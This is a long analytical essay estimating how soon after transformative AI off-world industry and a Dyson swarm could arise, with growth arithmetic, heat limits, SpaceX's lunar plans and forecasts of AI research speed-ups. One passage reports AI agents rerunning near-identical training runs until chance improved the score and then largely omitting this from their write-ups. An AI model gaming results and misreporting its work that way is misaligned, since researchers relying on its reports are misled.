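# How Soon After Transformative AI Large-Scale Space Industry Could Begin

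## What to count as the start and the finish

Space industry in the full sense would mean mines, refineries, factories and power stations beyond Earth that use mostly local material. Almost none of this exists. Satellites and probes run on their own solar panels, but people built nearly all of their hardware on Earth and launched it on rockets. A few robotic missions have collected laboratory quantities of material from asteroids.

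Labour is a large part of the reason. A worker on the Moon needs air, water, shielding from radiation and a ride home, and machines have so far needed people to build and repair them. Advanced artificial intelligence might remove that need. If AI-controlled robots could mine ore, smelt it and use the metal to build more robots and solar panels, an off-world industry could grow from its own output, with far more energy and material available to it than to any industry on Earth. The extreme case in the literature is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

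The time between the arrival of transformative AI and the growth of large-scale space industry matters to lawyers as well as engineers, because states have agreed on very little about who may take what in space, and this is roughly how long they have left to do so. Few estimates of it exist. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It recommends defining the technology concretely, then stating what the AI can do, how many copies run and what machinery they control, and only then estimating a time. Most disagreements about the time to large-scale space industry begin with people choosing different start and end points.

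### When the clock starts

The best-known definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers often take this for something milder. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blames loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", and points out that on six measures of human well-being and power the original industrial revolution outweighed the Black Death and both world wars. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found the word used so loosely that they split it into three levels. AI could transform one domain, as nuclear weapons did warfare; spread through most of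 life, as electricity did; or change the course of civilisation, as farming and steam power did. Someone who has the electricity level in mind may date the start of transformative AI many years earlier than someone who means a new industrial revolution.

For timing space industry, transformative AI is better defined by its abilities than by its effects, as AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, at a cost that leads to its wide use. A definition by effects is vague and, worse, starts the count too late. A robot economy that keeps doubling until it expands into space would itself be the transition, so counting from the transition would leave out part of the interval being measured. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) similarly uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI smart enough to do the work humans can do at a competitive price.

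Even among definitions based on ability, the wording can shift the date by years. By the end of 2025, the commentator Dean Ball was saying that Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, was basically AGI. Binder, writing in August 2026, thought current systems were not close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the term's ambiguity by tracking separate milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Another is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave two forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder, mid-2028 and mid-2030. The gap from there to expert-level AI is uncertain. One member of the AI Futures Project adjusted the group's model to cap the gap at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal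 odds for each option. All the group's current forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

A stricter test gives a later date. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that such a system exists. Supposing they do, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. On breadth this asks for more than transformative AI does. On price it asks for less, since few employers on Earth would pay five times the going rate for ordinary work. (Off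 Earth, where keeping a human worker alive costs vastly more than a salary, five times the terrestrial rate would be a bargain.)

Some of the spread between dates comes from how survey questions are worded, not from the technology. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers run by AI Impacts, respondents gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Asked when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, they gave even odds only by 2116. The first should more or less imply the second, so the 69-year gap is a reason not to rely on any single survey date.

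A factory needs physical work as well as cognitive work. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, proposed a later and more tangible milestone, which she called a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems with enough robots, mines, chip factories and power plants to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee trace most of this difference to robotics. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a robot that matches a person and a hundred million cheap, repairable ones. He expects a weaker version of the milestone, in which AI runs everything but people with cameras and earpieces do the awkward physical jobs, a decade or more earlier. That version might be enough for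 very fast growth on Earth, but an asteroid has no people to do those jobs.

Self-sufficiency is therefore a stage on the way to space industry and a poor choice for the start of the interval. Suppose the Automated Coder arrives in 2030, transformative AI in 2033 and a self-sufficient AI population in 2042, and that off-world power overtakes today's world energy use in 2060. The interval is then 30, 27 or 18 years, depending on which of the first three events counts as the start.

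### Four finishing lines

The finish is just as loosely defined. "Space industry" can mean anything from a single plant making rocket propellant from lunar ice to the dismantling of a planet. Four finish lines, labelled A to D, cover the range.

| Line | What has happened | Rough threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | A plant off Earth has turned out its first useful tonnage | Tonnes of propellant, metal or glass that somebody then uses |
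| B | An off-world industry grows mainly from its own output | Local plants make more than half the mass of new equipment |
| C | Off-world power equals humanity's present use | About 20 terawatts |
| D | Collectors capture a sizeable share of the Sun's output | 1% is about 4 trillion terawatts |

A space agency or mining company with enough money could cross line A using present methods, before transformative AI arrives. The interval for A would then be negative.

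Line B marks the point where space industry can sustain itself. After that, the industry's growth depends less on how much Earth sends and increasingly on how much the industry has already built. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* treats the same point as critical for a settlement, and describes how a base on Mars would at first need a continual supply of parts, fuel and people from Earth.

Line C is set at 20 terawatts, rounded up from the world's total energy supply in 2025. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts that supply at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts (19 trillion watts) over the year. This total counts the energy in fuel before engines and power stations lose much of it as waste heat, so 20 terawatts of electricity in space would do a good deal more work than the world's energy does now. Line C stays at 20 terawatts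 even if industry on Earth grows tenfold in the meantime, though reaching it would then no longer mean parity with Earth.

Line D is much further off than its place in the table suggests. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so even 1% of its output is about 190 billion times line C.

### Seed, closure, doubling time and delta-v

The seed is the equipment people send from Earth, from which everything else grows. 80,000 Hours compares self-replicating probes to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns. An industrial seed would be much messier, with diggers, furnaces, machine tools, solar panels, robots, and the computers to run them.

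No early seed could copy all of itself. Closure is the share of an industry's own parts, by mass, that it can make from local material, and the rest has to come from Earth. Even a small shortfall limits output. If rockets can deliver 10,000 tonnes of parts a year, an industry with 90% closure can build at most 100,000 tonnes of new machinery a year, however large it has become. At 99.9% closure, the limit is 10 million tonnes. An industry that has just crossed line B, with closure a little over one half, can still grow only as fast as rockets deliver the parts it can't make.

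Doubling time is how long a growing industry takes to double its capacity. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy on Earth, using 2017 American production methods, could double its output roughly every year, and notes that a two-year head start would then mean four times the production. Nobody has measured a doubling time off Earth, because no industry there has doubled yet. Researchers have to estimate it from how much energy and machinery each new machine requires and how long that machine takes to start producing.

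The remaining term is delta-v, the total change of speed a spacecraft must make to reach its destination. It matters more than distance because it determines how much propellant is needed. The ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass is e raised to the power of delta-v divided by exhaust speed, so the starting mass grows exponentially with delta-v. Going from low Earth orbit to the surface of the Moon takes about 6 kilometres per second. With a methane engine whose exhaust leaves at 3.7 kilometres per second, each tonne that lands (tanks and engines included) requires a starting mass of about five tonnes in orbit. Doubling the delta-v would raise that to roughly twenty-five tonnes.

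### The basic sum

With both ends fixed, the interval is a sum of stages:

total time = development + build-up on Earth + launch and transit + (number of doublings × doubling time)

number of doublings = log₂(final size ÷ seed size)

The logarithm to base 2 is the number of times the seed must double to reach the final size. Stages can overlap, since a company may build launchers while its engineers are still designing the mine, so for any given set of stage lengths, the sum is an upper limit on the total time.

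To illustrate the last term for line C, suppose off-world industry averages 10 watts per kilogram of equipment, counting furnaces and robots as well as solar panels. Then 20 terawatts requires 2 billion tonnes of equipment. A seed of 10,000 tonnes has to grow 200,000-fold to reach that, which takes about 17.6 doublings. This would take about 35 years with a doubling time of two years, or about 3 years with a doubling time of two months.

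| Seed (tonnes) | Doublings to line C | Years, doubling every two years | Years, doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.9 | 42 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 17.6 | 35 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 14.3 | 29 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.0 | 22 | 1.8 |

A seed a thousand times heavier (reading down the table) cuts the time by less than half, while a doubling time one-twelfth as long (reading across) cuts it to one-twelfth. If the doubling time stayed at two years, the senders would have to launch about 720 million tonnes, more than a third of the finished industry, to cut the time from 35 years to 3. The same logarithmic relationship reduces the effect of errors in the other sizes. If the average were 100 watts per kilogram instead of 10, the final mass would fall tenfold, but the number of doublings would fall by only 3.3.

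This is also how very large projects come to have short schedules on paper. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* calculated that a million-tonne colony that doubled every month would process the mass of Mercury in about four years. The commenter acknowledged that this leaves out constraints such as getting rid of heat. The arithmetic is correct, and nearly all the doubt is about the one-month doubling time, which the commenter did not support with any engineering.

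Line D needs about 37 doublings beyond line C if the target is 1% of sunlight, and only another 6.6 to capture all of it, so the exact meaning of "sizeable" hardly affects the date. The mass of the collectors affects it more. At 10 watts per kilogram, capturing 1% of the Sun's output would take slightly more material than Mercury contains, so builders could reach line D from a planet that size only with much lighter collectors.

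A single doubling time is a simplification. In Binder's model of the transition on Earth, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second, because the machines that build machines are scarce at first. An off-world industry could start slowly for the same reason, speed up as its closure rises, and slow again when it has used up the best sites. The doubling time used in the calculation has to be an average over the whole interval, and an average from only the fast middle years will make that interval look too short.

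The sum settles whether to wait for a bigger seed. A seed with ten times the mass saves 3.3 doublings, so it is worth a delay of up to about six and a half years if the industry will double every two years, but only about six and a half months if it will double every two months.

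## Published estimates and what each one assumes

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the most fully worked estimate of how fast industry could grow off Earth. It calculates that automated machines would need 31 years and 85 days to take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. The swarm would supply the large amount of energy needed to launch probes at every reachable galaxy. The paper argues that a spacefaring civilisation could easily reach other galaxies, which makes it odd that nobody has reached ours.

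If Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 31 years were too low by a factor of a hundred, it would hardly matter for their purpose, but it would matter a great deal for a forecast that used the number. Even 3,000 years is very short compared with the age of the galaxy. The estimate also has no start date. The 31 years begin when the first solar panels on Mercury start working, and Armstrong and Sandberg treat AI and self-replicating machines as things people could plausibly have "over the next few millennia".

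### Rebuilding the Mercury sum

The calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels already working on Mercury. It assumes that collectors turn a third of the sunlight that hits them into usable power, after losses from beaming it back to the planet. A tenth of that power launches material into space, and the rest is used to break up and refine rock or is lost as waste. The calculation also assumes that half the planet's material is good enough to make collectors. Each batch is assumed to take five years to process and place in orbit.

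Sunlight at Mercury carries about 9,200 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors yields about 3 gigawatts, of which the launchers use 300 megawatts. Lifting a kilogram out of Mercury's gravity takes about 9 megajoules, so the launchers can lift 34 kilograms a second, or roughly a million tonnes a year. Half of that material becomes collectors, at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, so the original square kilometre produces about 140 square kilometres of new collectors a year.

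Over five years, then, one square kilometre supplies the material for nearly 700. A complete shell around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. Starting from one square kilometre, six five-year rounds of this growth would exceed that area. They would take 30 years, which is close to the published figure.

Armstrong and Sandberg's five years is the lag between committing material to a collector and getting power from it, though forum readers often call it a doubling time. If the swarm doubled every five years, growing from one square kilometre to a full shell would take about 55 doublings, or about 276 years. Armstrong and Sandberg also found that Mercury loses most of its mass in the last four years, whereas with five-year doublings it would lose less than half in that time.

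The six-round version is slightly crude, because material launched late in a round also arrives late. A better version is a growth equation with a delay in it:

collector area added per year = 137 × collector area working five years earlier

Growth under this rule is uneven at first, then settles into doubling about every eight months. Lifting the whole planet takes about 36 years. If the unusable half of the rock can be left on the ground, the time falls to about 31 years, very close to Armstrong and Sandberg's own result.

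With the equation in hand it is easy to see which input matters.

| Lag | Doubling time once growth settles | Years to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 36 |
| 1 year | 2.3 months | 10 |
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.7 |

No other assumption affects the result as much as the five-year lag. Doubling the share of power used for lifting shortens the timeline by about four years. Using half the useful metal for diggers, smelters and launchers, which the original calculation leaves out, adds four or five. Armstrong and Sandberg are right that most details make little difference under exponential growth, but the lag is an exception. Without it, the collectors would double every two days. Energy is so plentiful in this calculation that the lag has to account for all the other difficulties, including the time it takes to build the factories.

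"Eternity in Six Hours" supports its five-year figure only by noting that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit. That suggests placing the collectors won't take longer than five years, but it has no bearing on how fast a smelter can be built. The paper also describes a self-replicating probe, designed by Robert Freitas in 1980, that would need 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel so slowly. The paper uses the probe as an upper limit on a replicator's mass and not as a guide to speed, but the example shows how widely replication times can vary between designs.

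The Mercury project passes finish line C from the previous section (20 terawatts) after about 11 years, with only roughly 6,600 square kilometres of collectors. Nearly all of that time is spent waiting for the first two batches. It passes line D (1% of the Sun's output) after 32 to 36 years.

These dates depend on very light equipment. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, each kilogram of collector delivers about 780 watts, whereas the earlier illustration assumed 10 watts per kilogram for a whole industry. Armstrong and Sandberg got the 3.92 figure by dividing half the mass of Mercury by the area of the shell, not from a collector design. That is equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which they judged ample. The dates also leave out the years needed to design the first plant, ship it to Mercury and get it running.

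### Can Mercury shed the heat?

Towards the end of the project, a large part of the Sun's output would be arriving at one small planet. The power could be delivered, because Armstrong and Sandberg have the collectors convert the sunlight to electricity and beam the power back. Mirrors can't focus sunlight to a spot hotter than the Sun's surface, but electricity can heat things well beyond that temperature. The remaining problem is what happens to the power after it arrives.

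thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, worked through the consequences. A planet in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If all the Sun's power ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to get rid of it. Launchers would have melted long before. Pulling the whole planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, so the hottest temperature the machinery can stand sets a minimum time for the job.

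| Surface temperature | State of materials | Years if half the energy lifts rock | Years if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock and iron are solid | 14,000 | 120,000 |
| 2,000 K | Iron and silicates melt at about this point | 850 | 7,600 |
| 3,000 K | Iron and silicates boil at about this point | 170 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 K | Even tantalum hafnium carbide, among the most heat-resistant solids known, melts | 53 | 480 |

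The third column uses thequantummilkman's assumption that each joule of lifting leaves one joule of heat. The fourth uses Armstrong and Sandberg's split and assumes that the other nine-tenths of the energy all becomes heat on the planet, which overstates the heat if some of the refining happens in orbit. Under either assumption, 31 years is too short for the whole planet, and the heat limit would start to slow the work after about two decades.

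Burying the waste heat inside Mercury would soon fail because, at full solar power, the entire planet would warm by about two degrees a second. A better proposal is to throw rock a few hundred metres up and have a heavy satellite scoop it up on a close pass. Much of the waste heat would then end up in the satellite, which can cool off elsewhere, but nobody has worked out whether the scoop would survive the impact.

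The simpler reply is to use less of the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves expected the collectors to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, on a frame of stiffer struts. Iron that thin weighs 8 grams per square metre. Allowing ten times as much for the struts and everything else, a full swarm would need about 1% of Mercury's mass, and a swarm that catches 1% of sunlight would need a hundredth of that. Lifting enough rock for the smaller swarm, with half of it wasted, would take between 4 and 41 years at 1,000 kelvin, depending on which split of the energy applies. Sandberg has since come to prefer very light foil collectors of this general kind, for which the largest asteroids would be enough. (A film only reflects light, so the generators would add some mass back.)

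Asteroids also avoid the heat problem more directly, because the rock is already in small pieces spread over an enormous region, and each piece can radiate its own heat. The asteroid belt holds less than 1% as much material as Mercury, but at 80 grams per square metre the 1% swarm would use only about a seventieth of the belt. Sunlight is much weaker there, so the industry would grow more slowly at first. thequantummilkman suggests starting at Mercury and moving to the belt when the planet gets too hot.

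Heat therefore rules out dismantling Mercury on the published schedule, but it doesn't affect the earlier part of the curve. At 1,000 kelvin the planet can radiate about 200,000 times the power at line C, so the objection has no bearing on when off-world industry will match the energy use of today's world.

### Informal dates for a Dyson swarm

Forecasters on internet forums tend to start with the Mercury calculation and adjust it. One estimated that construction would start between 2035 and 2060 and that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years. This forecaster had redone the calculation with asteroids instead of Mercury, orbits closer to the Sun and an allowance for refining, but did not publish the working and called the dates a subjective opinion.

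Taken at face value, the range puts completion between 2055 and 2120. The start date mostly reflects a view about when transformative AI will arrive, so only the 20 to 60 years are relevant to the interval after its arrival. The full interval may be longer, because the estimate counts from the start of construction and leaves out the time needed to develop the machines and build up an asteroid mining business.

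One commenter replied that the work could take much less than 20 years if the industry doubled in well under a year, and cited the four-year Mercury schedule from the previous section. The person who proposed the range partly agreed, saying that five years seemed too long for capable robots to turn asteroid rock into collectors and guessing that it might take days or weeks. The table of lags shows how much time that would save. But the same person suspected that a shortage would limit the speed, perhaps of a rare material for the onboard computers or of argon for ion thrusters. Nobody in the exchange had an engineering estimate for the slowest part.

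### SpaceX's lunar timetable

SpaceX has published larger ambitions than any other rocket operator. In February 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the company had shifted its focus to "a self-growing city on the Moon". Quartz reported that Musk thought SpaceX could achieve this in less than 10 years, while a city on Mars would take 20 or more.

SpaceX bought Musk's AI firm xAI the same month and said the lunar industry would help it put AI data centres in orbit. According to The Journal of Space Commerce's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Build Space-Based AI Data Centers*, the announcement envisaged launching a million tonnes of satellites a year from Earth. At 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, that would add 100 gigawatts a year. For anything larger, SpaceX proposes factories on the Moon that would make satellites from local material, and an electromagnetic launcher, called a mass driver, that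 would send them into space. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes Musk's figure of 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year for the lunar operation.

Satellites launched from Earth at 100 gigawatts a year would take 200 years to reach line C, even if none wore out, while the lunar rate would pass it in one to two weeks. If lunar satellites also manage 100 kilowatts per tonne, the factories would have to produce 5 to 10 billion tonnes of them a year, several times the world's annual steel production. The mass driver would have to launch at least 150 tonnes every second, around the clock.

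Output on that scale requires factories that build factories, but SpaceX has described something more modest. Its IPO prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists manufacturing and energy production on the Moon among its growth strategies. *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026), an account of the company's August earnings call, reports that the Moon would supply the bulk of each satellite, while chips and some other materials would come from Earth. Jaret Matthews, who runs the rover company Astrolab, told Gerut that the factories would arrive in pieces and be assembled on the surface.

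A factory made entirely of equipment from Earth could produce satellites that are mostly lunar material by weight. It would cross line A easily but might never cross line B, because its output would grow only when rockets brought more equipment. The term "self-growing" suggests that Musk means more than this. Without a figure for closure or for the city's doubling time, we can't tell whether the ten-year target refers to an industry that reproduces itself or to a large base that keeps getting deliveries.

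According to a16z's *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun*, one of the two awards in Musk's pay package depends on SpaceX running data centres in space that draw at least 100 terawatts, five times line C. The condition shows the scale of the ambition but is not evidence of when SpaceX will meet it.

SpaceX's record on dates is mixed. In 2017 Musk aimed to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022 using the rocket now called Starship, which the lunar plan also relies on. By June 2026 Starship had made 12 test flights, and SpaceX expected in its prospectus that it would begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year. Yet the February plans reportedly included an uncrewed Moon landing as early as March 2027 (Particle.news, *Musk Pivots SpaceX to the Moon With 'Moonbase Alpha'*). A landing that month would come at most nine months after Starship's first delivery to orbit. Ryan Westerdahl, a former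 SpaceX engineer, told Gerut that Musk is "usually off by a few years".

A few years' delay would matter little to an estimate measured in decades, but SpaceX gives few dates for the stage when growth would begin. The prospectus's glossary gives 2028 as the earliest year for orbital computing satellites, but it gives no date for the lunar mass driver, which it defines only as something the company intends to build. The filing also warns that lunar industry relies on unproven technology and "may not achieve commercial viability", as quoted in Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Securities law requires such warnings, so they reveal little about what SpaceX's engineers privately expect.

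Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* takes a more useful approach to the nearer-term question of data centres in orbit. It finds that the economic case depends almost entirely on Starship becoming about as reusable as SpaceX's Falcon rockets. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion knows which assumption to dispute, and launch records will eventually show whether that assumption was correct.

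### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Clock starts | Finish | Doubling time | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 1 km² of panels working on Mercury, no date | Planet dismantled after 31 years | About 8 months, implied by the 5-year lag | Development, delivery of the first plant, building factories, heat |
| Informal swarm forecast | Start of construction, 2035–2060 | Full swarm 20–60 years later | Not given | Development and early mining, published working |
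| Musk's lunar city | February 2026 | "Self-growing" in under 10 years | Not given | Closure, meaning of "self-growing" |
| SpaceX satellites from Earth | When launches reach a million tonnes a year | 100 gigawatts added each year | None, growth is linear | Replacement of worn-out satellites |

The estimates use such different endpoints that averaging them would be meaningless. The table has no column for AI because the sources contain little information about it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can automate any task, but don't specify how intelligent the machines are or how many there are. In the informal forecast, AI's main role is to determine when construction starts. SpaceX expects robots to do the work on the Moon, but its lunar target doesn't depend on any stated level of ability.

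Epoch AI criticized this gap in July 2026. Its researchers think it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. They are less sure that a large population of brilliant AIs would then soon produce any given technology. Their example is Cotra's prediction that near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology would probably follow within a year or two of that process starting. The prediction doesn't include an estimate of how hard such a spacecraft would be to build, though it might still be correct.

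Epoch AI admires Armstrong and Sandberg's style of work, known as exploratory engineering, in which researchers work out what known physics would allow long before anyone can build it. The method has had some successes. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuel could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose its examples selectively and that a list of the failures might be less flattering. The method is also less reliable for predicting dates. Nobody could have used Tsiolkovsky's equation to predict that a rocket would reach space in 1944. Likewise, the Mercury calculation is good evidence that a swarm is possible but much weaker evidence that it would take 31 years.

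Epoch AI wants estimates to include an explicit assumption about the workers, such as a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. If these AIs could build the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too, so there is no need to model a superintelligence in detail. If they couldn't, people would at least know what they were disagreeing about. Epoch AI could think of only one person who had done this publicly, Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in weeks.

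Nobody has done the same for the five-year lag on Mercury. It would mean listing the machines that turn rock into a working collector, finding the one that takes longest to build, and working out how much of that time comes from a shortage of skilled labour. AI could shorten that part. The rest is time spent waiting for furnaces to heat, metal to cool and parts to arrive, which adding more experts would not shorten.

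## How far AI could shorten design and testing

Development, the first term in the sum, is the work of turning a rough idea for an off-world factory into a machine reliable enough to launch. Most of the estimates in the previous section leave it out. How much AI could shorten it depends on how fast AI improves after transformative AI arrives, and on how much of the work is thinking.

### Takeoff speed

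Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from matching human experts to far exceeding them. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI could do AI research. Better AI would find better algorithms, which could let the same chips run more AIs, or smarter ones, to look for the next improvement.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that whether the feedback loop sustains itself depends largely on how much algorithms improve when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. If they become at least twice as good, the loop continues, because each gain is large enough to drive the next. If they improve only 1.5-fold, each gain is smaller than the last and progress soon slows again. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the odds of accelerating progress from this loop at about even.

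Published models disagree widely about the pace. In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and possibly ten years' worth. At the recent pace, three years of efficiency gains would let the chips that run 10 million digital workers run about 270 million. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the steepest part of the takeoff lasts three months to a year. Economists tend to prefer Epoch AI's GATE model, in which chip production and robots drive most of the acceleration. There, the acceleration takes 5 to 20 years, including the growth of industry. According to 80,000 Hours, experts give a 10% chance that AI will become vastly more capable than people within two years of AGI.

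### A century in a decade

Even very capable AI would have to invent a lunar smelter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI would speed up technology in general, so that a century of progress would take about ten years.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured by the number of people it would take to do the same work, is on course to grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing capacity for running AIs grows 2.5-fold a year and each unit of capacity does ten times as much work as it did the year before. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a tiny share of the research. Once AI's share is comparable to the human share, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's rate.

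Forethought calculates that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the ten years. A rough check gives a similar number. If research effort grows 4% a year, a century of it adds up to about 1,260 times this year's effort. Effort that doubled every year would reach a slightly higher total, about 1,480 times this year's, in a decade. Annual effort would by then have grown about 1,000-fold. Forethought's model also accounts for ideas getting harder to find and for each researcher contributing less when more work at once. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches people, or about ten-million-fold in the decade.

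The obvious objection is that design and testing also require physical experiments. Forethought allows for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which its conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of more than a thousand. But the allowance is a guess, and it assumes that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. That is reasonable in the search for a new alloy, where theory can narrow down the candidates, but much less so for a bearing that has to turn for five years in lunar dust.

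The century of progress is also an average over all fields. Forethought points out that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects could account for it even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Mining machinery, too, could advance only ten or twenty years in the same decade.

### Automated research in late 2026

AI can't yet do a researcher's whole job, but the share it can do is growing quickly. METR tracks how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI's success rate falls to about half. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), that length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

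*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and said it expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

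Agents are much worse at inventing something new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a training method, then compared the results with a human method that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier work, and Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mostly left this out. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still fell short of it. A space programme that relied on agents like these would have to check their claims on a test stand, so it might need more physical tests than a human programme does.

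A study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much research as a whole speeds up when thinking gets faster. METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

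*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster research labour would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from bigger training runs, so algorithmic discoveries would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total. Discoveries also depend on computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the speed of labour, so labour would have to be four to nine times as fast. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates about tenfold, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

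Researchers who work ten times as fast may only double the pace of progress, even in a field where experiments run on computers. Spacecraft engineers may gain less because they also have to wait for metal parts. The speedup could grow beyond a doubling, however. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt METR's conclusions, as Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform*. Use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers rose by about 900% from July, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also explain this, and would be a small example of the problem that hardware programmes face.

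### Thinking time and testing time

AI can speed up design, simulation, software and planning by adding more workers and by thinking faster than people. The faster thinking matters because ten engineers rarely finish a job ten times as fast as one. But greater intelligence doesn't remove the time needed to build a prototype, run a pump until it wears out, or fly a lander and wait for the results. For example, a machine that must survive a year on the Moon will go through about twelve nights, each two weeks long. A test chamber can alternate heat and cold faster than that, but engineers then have to show that the faster cycle does the same damage.

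For steps that follow one another, the arithmetic is simple:

programme time = (thinking time ÷ speed-up of thinking) + (testing time ÷ speed-up of testing)

If thinking takes up 70% of the elapsed time in a ten-year programme and physical testing the other 30%, even infinitely fast thinking would leave three years of testing. Faster thinking would save less time if some parts were already being designed while others were tested.

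| Speed-up of thinking | Years if testing takes as long as before | Years if testing is twice as fast | Years under Cotra's square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 times | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Cotra's rule is about AI research, and applying it to spacecraft is a stretch, but it shows that the dispute is over how much testing thought can replace. The rule sets no minimum development time, because it lets extra thinking make up for missing experiments indefinitely. With ten times as much thinking, it gives nearly the same answer as the fixed split. With a thousand times as much, it gives about four months, while the fixed split gives about three years. People who expect superintelligence to build anything within months are assuming that thought can replace nearly all testing.

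### What the Starship flights suggest

The 30% figure is only an illustration, but Starship's flight record provides a rough check on it. SpaceX flew the rocket eleven times between April 2023 and October 2025, a span of 907 days. No flight lasted much more than an hour, so flying took less than half a day in total. SpaceX spent the rest of the time repairing the launch pad, building and ground-testing vehicles, investigating failures, redesigning parts and waiting for licences.

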